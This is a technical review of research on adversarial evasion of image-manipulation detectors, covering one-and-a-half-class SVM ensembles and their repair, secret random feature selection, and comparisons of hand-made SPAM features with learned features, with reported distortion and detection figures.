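Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. Most originals lie within 1 unit of the point (0, 0), and edited photographs lie within 1 unit of (4, 0). A two-class SVM learns from both groups and draws a line halfway between them, at 2 on the first axis. An attacker who starts with an edited photograph at (4, 0) has to move it just over 2 units to cross the line. The SVM also classifies images unlike any in its training data, so a cartoon at (1, 30) counts as an original even though no photographs are near it.

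A one-class SVM trained only on originals would instead draw a circle around them. With a radius of 1, the circle excludes the cartoon, and the attacker has to move the edited photograph 3 units to get inside. But the training data contains no edited photographs to show where the boundary needs to be tight. If a few stray originals lie at (0, 3.5), a circle wide enough to include them also includes an edited photograph at (3.2, 0), which the line would have detected.

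Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, proposed combining the two approaches and tested the combination on spam and malware. For photographs, the one-and-a-half-class classifier has four parts:

1. A two-class SVM separates originals from edited photographs.
2. A one-class SVM encloses the originals.
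3. Another one-class SVM encloses the edited photographs.
4. A final one-class SVM takes the other three scores as its input. It learns only from the scores of originals, and it flags a photograph whose three scores fall outside the region it has enclosed.

The first three SVMs use the same features and differ in their training data. They therefore vary much less than the members of an ensemble that combines, say, pixel statistics with a deep network.

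### The first test on photographs

Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*, were the first to try this ensemble in image forensics. They used the 686-number version of the SPAM features and trained on 5,000 uncompressed photographs and their edited versions. The edits were enlargement by a factor of 1.3, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 by 3 block around it) and local contrast enhancement.

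Without an attack, the two-class SVM had an AUROC of 100% for all three edits and the ensemble had 99%. The one-class SVMs had between 95% and 99%. JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced accuracy on resized photographs to 90% for the two-class SVM and 88% for the ensemble. The ensemble did better than the two-class SVM with added noise, scoring 83% against 74% at the strongest level. At that level, though, the one-class SVM for edited photographs scored 89% by itself.

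Barni and colleagues then attacked 100 photographs for each edit. When the attacker targeted only the two-class SVM, every photograph fooled that SVM and none fooled the ensemble. When the attacker targeted the ensemble, every photograph fooled it, but the attack had to change the pixels more. The table gives the mean squared change per pixel, where 0.10 is equivalent to changing one pixel in ten by one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

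| Edit the attacker hides | Two-class SVM | Ensemble | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 70% |
| Median filter | 0.22 | 0.60 | 173% |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.27 | 0.43 | 59% |

Barni and colleagues write that the change more than doubled for resizing and contrast enhancement and almost doubled for the median filter, which doesn't match these figures. The change would be invisible by either account.

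The individual classifiers' results are more worrying than the size of the change. Of the 100 resized photographs that fooled the ensemble, only one fooled the SVM that encloses originals, and only nine fooled the SVM that encloses edited photographs. At least 90 therefore passed even though both one-class SVMs had classified them correctly. Barni and colleagues take this to confirm that one-class SVMs are hard to attack. But it also means that the attacker could usually ignore them, because fooling the two-class SVM by a wide enough margin also fooled the ensemble.

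### Why the ensemble overruled its members

Lorch and colleagues investigated this in 2023 with 999 photographs, which they cut into patches of 512 by 512 pixels. They used the smaller set of 50 SPAM features and developed a stronger attack that works from inside the classifier. With resized patches, they found the same weakness in a milder form. All 100 attacked patches fooled the ensemble, although the SVM for originals had rejected 81 and the SVM for edited photographs had recognised 23. They traced the problem to three faults in the final SVM.

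One problem is that the three scores were not on a common scale. The final SVM classifies a photograph by its distance from the originals in its training data, so a score with a large range dominates. Suppose the two-class score of originals varies between 40 and 60, while the other two scores vary between −1 and 1. Two ordinary originals can then be 20 units apart, while a photograph that both one-class SVMs strongly reject may be less than 3 units from one that they both accept. The one-class scores therefore have little effect on the result. When Lorch and colleagues trained the ensemble to detect blurring, these scores were almost 100 times smaller than the two-class score. They barely affected the final SVM's output, and the ensemble was about as easy to fool as the two-class SVM alone.

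The region that the final SVM accepts is also too large. Barni and colleagues tried to keep it small by treating a missed edit as nine times as bad as a false alarm when they chose the SVM's settings. But the region only has to include the originals and exclude the edited photographs in the data, so it can still spread into the empty space between the two groups, where the other SVMs would raise an alarm. Lorch and colleagues found that it even included combinations of scores that both the two-class SVM and the SVM for originals classify as edited.

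The third fault is the region's shape, which is roughly an ellipsoid. The final SVM therefore gives its highest confidence to photographs with middling scores from the other SVMs, and rejects some whose scores mark them most strongly as originals. This helps an attacker when an analyst makes the detector stricter. Suppose higher scores are stronger evidence of an original, originals' scores are spread evenly from 1 to 9, and the analyst accepts only a quarter of the originals. An attacker would have to reach 7 if the detector accepted the highest scores, from 7 to 9, but only 4 if it accepted the middle ones, from 4 to 6.

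### Three thresholds instead of an ellipsoid

As a simple fix, Lorch and colleagues propose putting the three scores on the same scale, giving each its own threshold, and accepting a photograph only if all three scores are on the right side of their thresholds. In effect, this is the any-flag rule, since one score on the wrong side is enough to flag the photograph. They call the thresholds axis-aligned splits because each one applies to a single score.

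They also use a smooth version, which makes it possible to attack the ensemble with gradients and so to test it properly. If $d_i$ is a rescaled score, with higher values for originals, and $t_i$ is its threshold, the ensemble accepts the photograph when

$$\prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(d_i-t_i)}} \ge b.$$

The constant $s$ sets how sharp the thresholds are. With $s = 5$, three scores that each exceed their threshold by 1 give a product of 0.98. If one score is instead 1 below its threshold, the product drops to 0.007, and the ensemble flags the photograph at any reasonable $b$.

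The next table shows how much distortion the stronger attack needed to hide resizing. Lorch and colleagues measure distortion as the square root of the mean squared change, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in the previous table. The first row uses each detector's default threshold, and the others use thresholds strict enough to flag the stated share of originals.

| Originals flagged | Two-class SVM | Original ensemble | Repaired ensemble |
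|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| 1% | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| 25% | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.343 |
| 75% | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.407 |
| 90% | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.476 |

The original ensemble was harder to fool than the two-class SVM at the default threshold but easier to fool at every other setting. The older attack produced the same pattern. The attacker now had to fool the repaired ensemble's members, and needed 14% to 45% more distortion than against the original ensemble. At the 1% setting, 99 of the 100 attacked patches fooled the SVM for originals, compared with 29 for the original ensemble.

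The repaired ensemble's advantage over a single SVM is much less clear. At the default thresholds, fooling the ensemble took 37% more distortion than fooling the SVM. But the two-class SVM separates originals from edited photographs by a wide gap, and its default boundary lies inside that gap. Moving the boundary until it flags 1% of originals raises the required distortion from 0.193 to 0.282, slightly above the repaired ensemble's 0.280. An analyst could therefore get the same protection from one SVM by changing its threshold.

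The repaired ensemble is clearly ahead only in the last three rows, where a detector would flag at least half of all originals, more false alarms than any analyst would accept. Those rows still matter if the attacker needs a safety margin, for example because a website will recompress the picture or because the attacker has only an imperfect copy of the detector. Such an attacker has to push the photograph well past the threshold, which the repaired ensemble makes harder.

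Results for the other edits were mixed. The repaired ensemble was the hardest of the three to fool on blurred images, but on median-filtered images it was easier to fool than the two-class SVM, both at the default threshold and at 1%. The SVM for originals was only 95% accurate on the median-filter task, so the ensemble had to ignore its weaker rejections to avoid too many false alarms. Lorch and colleagues conclude that each member must reject few originals, even if it then misses more edits, because another member may catch them.

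### Keeping the features secret

Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, trained an SVM on a small random subset of the same 686 SPAM features and hid only the choice of subset from the attacker. The attacker knew the full list of features, the training photographs and the type of detector, and so attacked an SVM that used all 686.

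Chen and colleagues explain with a simplified model why such an attack may fail. Suppose all the features are independent and equally informative, and the secret subset contains a share $\eta$ of them. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations between the full detector's average score for edited photographs and its threshold. An attack of strength $\alpha = 1$ moves a typical edited photograph exactly to the threshold, and a larger $\alpha$ moves it further. For the detector with the secret subset, the distance under attack becomes

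$$z_{\text{attack}} = \frac{z\,\eta\,(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\eta + \eta^2\alpha(\alpha-2)}}.$$

With 300 features, $z = 4$ and $\alpha = 1.2$, the full detector misses nearly every attacked photograph. A detector that uses only 20 of the features misses about 58%, because the attack spreads its effect over all 300 and only a fifteenth of it reaches those 20. But the smaller detector is less accurate when there is no attack, with errors on about 15% of photographs.

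Real features depend on one another, which helps the defender in two ways. First, they overlap, so a few of them carry most of the information. Second, the best direction for pushing all the features together is a poor one for the subset, so the attacker gains less by pushing harder. This second effect was stronger when Chen and colleagues put the features on a common scale.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attack on the full detector fooled it every time. Against detectors with 20 secret features, it hid contrast enhancement in 36% to 55% of photographs and median filtering in 29% to 59%, depending on how far the attacker pushed past the threshold. Without an attack, these detectors missed 1.3% of contrast enhancements and no median filtering. The researchers summarise the success rate as below 40%, which is true only of the weaker attacks. They argue that these odds may still discourage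 an attacker who must succeed.

An attacker doesn't have to guess which 20 of the 686 features a detector uses, even though there are about $10^{38}$ possible choices. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who trained 50 or 100 detectors on random subsets of the same size and attacked their average. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector when the target detected contrast enhancement, and less well when it detected median filtering. The attack improved as the number of detectors grew. In this test, the attacker changed the features directly, not the pixels.

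The protection also assumes that the attacker can't submit photographs and see the verdicts, which the attackers of D4 could do. A secret therefore suits a forensic laboratory that examines evidence in private better than a public website that checks uploads. If the subset leaked, the attacker could train an SVM on the same features and photographs and attack that. The one-and-a-half-class classifier doesn't depend on a secret, although an analyst could add one.

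### An SVM and a neural network on secret deep features

In *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to deep features. They trained convolutional networks to detect shrinking, median filtering and contrast enhancement, then kept only a random subset of the activations that enter each network's final layers. They fed these activations to two kinds of detector, a retrained copy of the network's fully connected final layers and an SVM. The abstract calls the SVM linear, but the experiments used a Gaussian kernel, which produces curved decision boundaries.

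The attacker targeted the original network and didn't know about the new detectors. For the L-BFGS attack and a network with three convolutional layers, the table shows the share of attacked patches that each detector still recognised as edited.

| Edit | Fully connected, all 1,728 features | SVM, all 1,728 features | Fully connected, 30 features | SVM, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 20.3% | 39.4% | 48.8% | 69.6% |
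| Median filter | 39.7% | 5.0% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Contrast enhancement | 35.1% | 38.6% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Here, choosing 30 features at random helped both detectors with every edit. Across three attacks and two original networks, the SVM with 30 features recognised more attacked patches than the fully connected network in all 12 tests on shrinking and contrast enhancement, but fewer in all six tests on median filtering. Some of the differences were only a fraction of a point.

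Part of the SVM's lead may come from extra false alarms, which the results for attacked images leave out. For contrast enhancement, both detectors with 30 features were about 80% accurate without an attack, yet they recognised about 90% of the patches altered by two of the attacks. This suggests they wrongly flagged many originals. The detectors also weren't compared at the same false-positive rate.

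Keeping a random choice of features secret was sometimes unnecessary. With a deeper original network, retrained detectors that used all 3,200 features still recognised about 90% of shrunken patches attacked with PGD. Retraining the final layers on fewer photographs was enough to spoil the attack. In one case, the random choice lowered the SVM's detection of shrunken patches under L-BFGS from 83.8% to 76.0%. Attacks in image forensics seem to transfer less readily than attacks on ordinary classifiers, so Lorch and colleagues suggest combining several different convolutional networks. This would protect less against an attacker who knows all the networks.

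### Do hand-made features resist evasion better?

Lorch and colleagues acknowledge that learned features are replacing hand-made ones, but say that SPAM features are still more robust against evasion. As evidence, they trained EfficientNet-B0 on the same patches and found that it detected all three edits with 100% accuracy but was far easier to fool. Making it miss resizing took a distortion of 0.041, equivalent to changing about one pixel in 600 by one brightness step. The two-class SVM required 0.193, or about one pixel in 27, and the repaired ensemble 0.264, or about one in 14.

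A single SVM already accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the network and the repaired ensemble, so the features, or how the SVM used them, mattered more than combining classifiers. The network was also easy to fool on the other edits, at 0.024 for median filtering and 0.026 for blurring.

The comparison probably makes the SVMs look somewhat more robust than they are. SPAM features involve rounding, so an attacker has only an approximate gradient, while the network's gradient is exact. A better attack could reduce the distortion needed to fool the SVMs. The attack by Lorch and colleagues already cut it from 0.496 to 0.355 for the two-class SVM at the strictest setting, but closing the nearly fivefold gap would take a much larger improvement.

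Other evidence is less favourable to hand-made features. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi found that contrast enhancement took less change to hide from their two-class SVM (a mean squared change of 0.27) than from a smaller convolutional network (0.347), though they used a different attack on each. Resizing and median filtering took less change to hide from the network than from the SVMs. SRNet, which learns its features, detected far more of Bonnet and colleagues' disguised images than a classifier with hand-made features did.

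None of these comparisons includes a network trained to resist attacks. Such training has helped ordinary image classifiers, possibly because it makes them rely on features such as the shape of an object, which an attacker can't change without people noticing. *Deepfake Media Forensics* points out that it is unclear whether image forensics has equivalent features. People can't see the traces of resizing, for example, so an attacker can remove them without anyone noticing.

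The evidence therefore supports the claim of Lorch and colleagues well for SPAM features against one ordinary network on three edits, but not for hand-made features in general. Later tests are hard to find. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) repeats, as background rather than as a result, that forensic features resist small perturbations but adapt poorly to new kinds of manipulation. *ForensicFormer* (2026) describes a learned detector that combines three levels of analysis and trains on adversarial images, but its developers concede that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector may still fool it.
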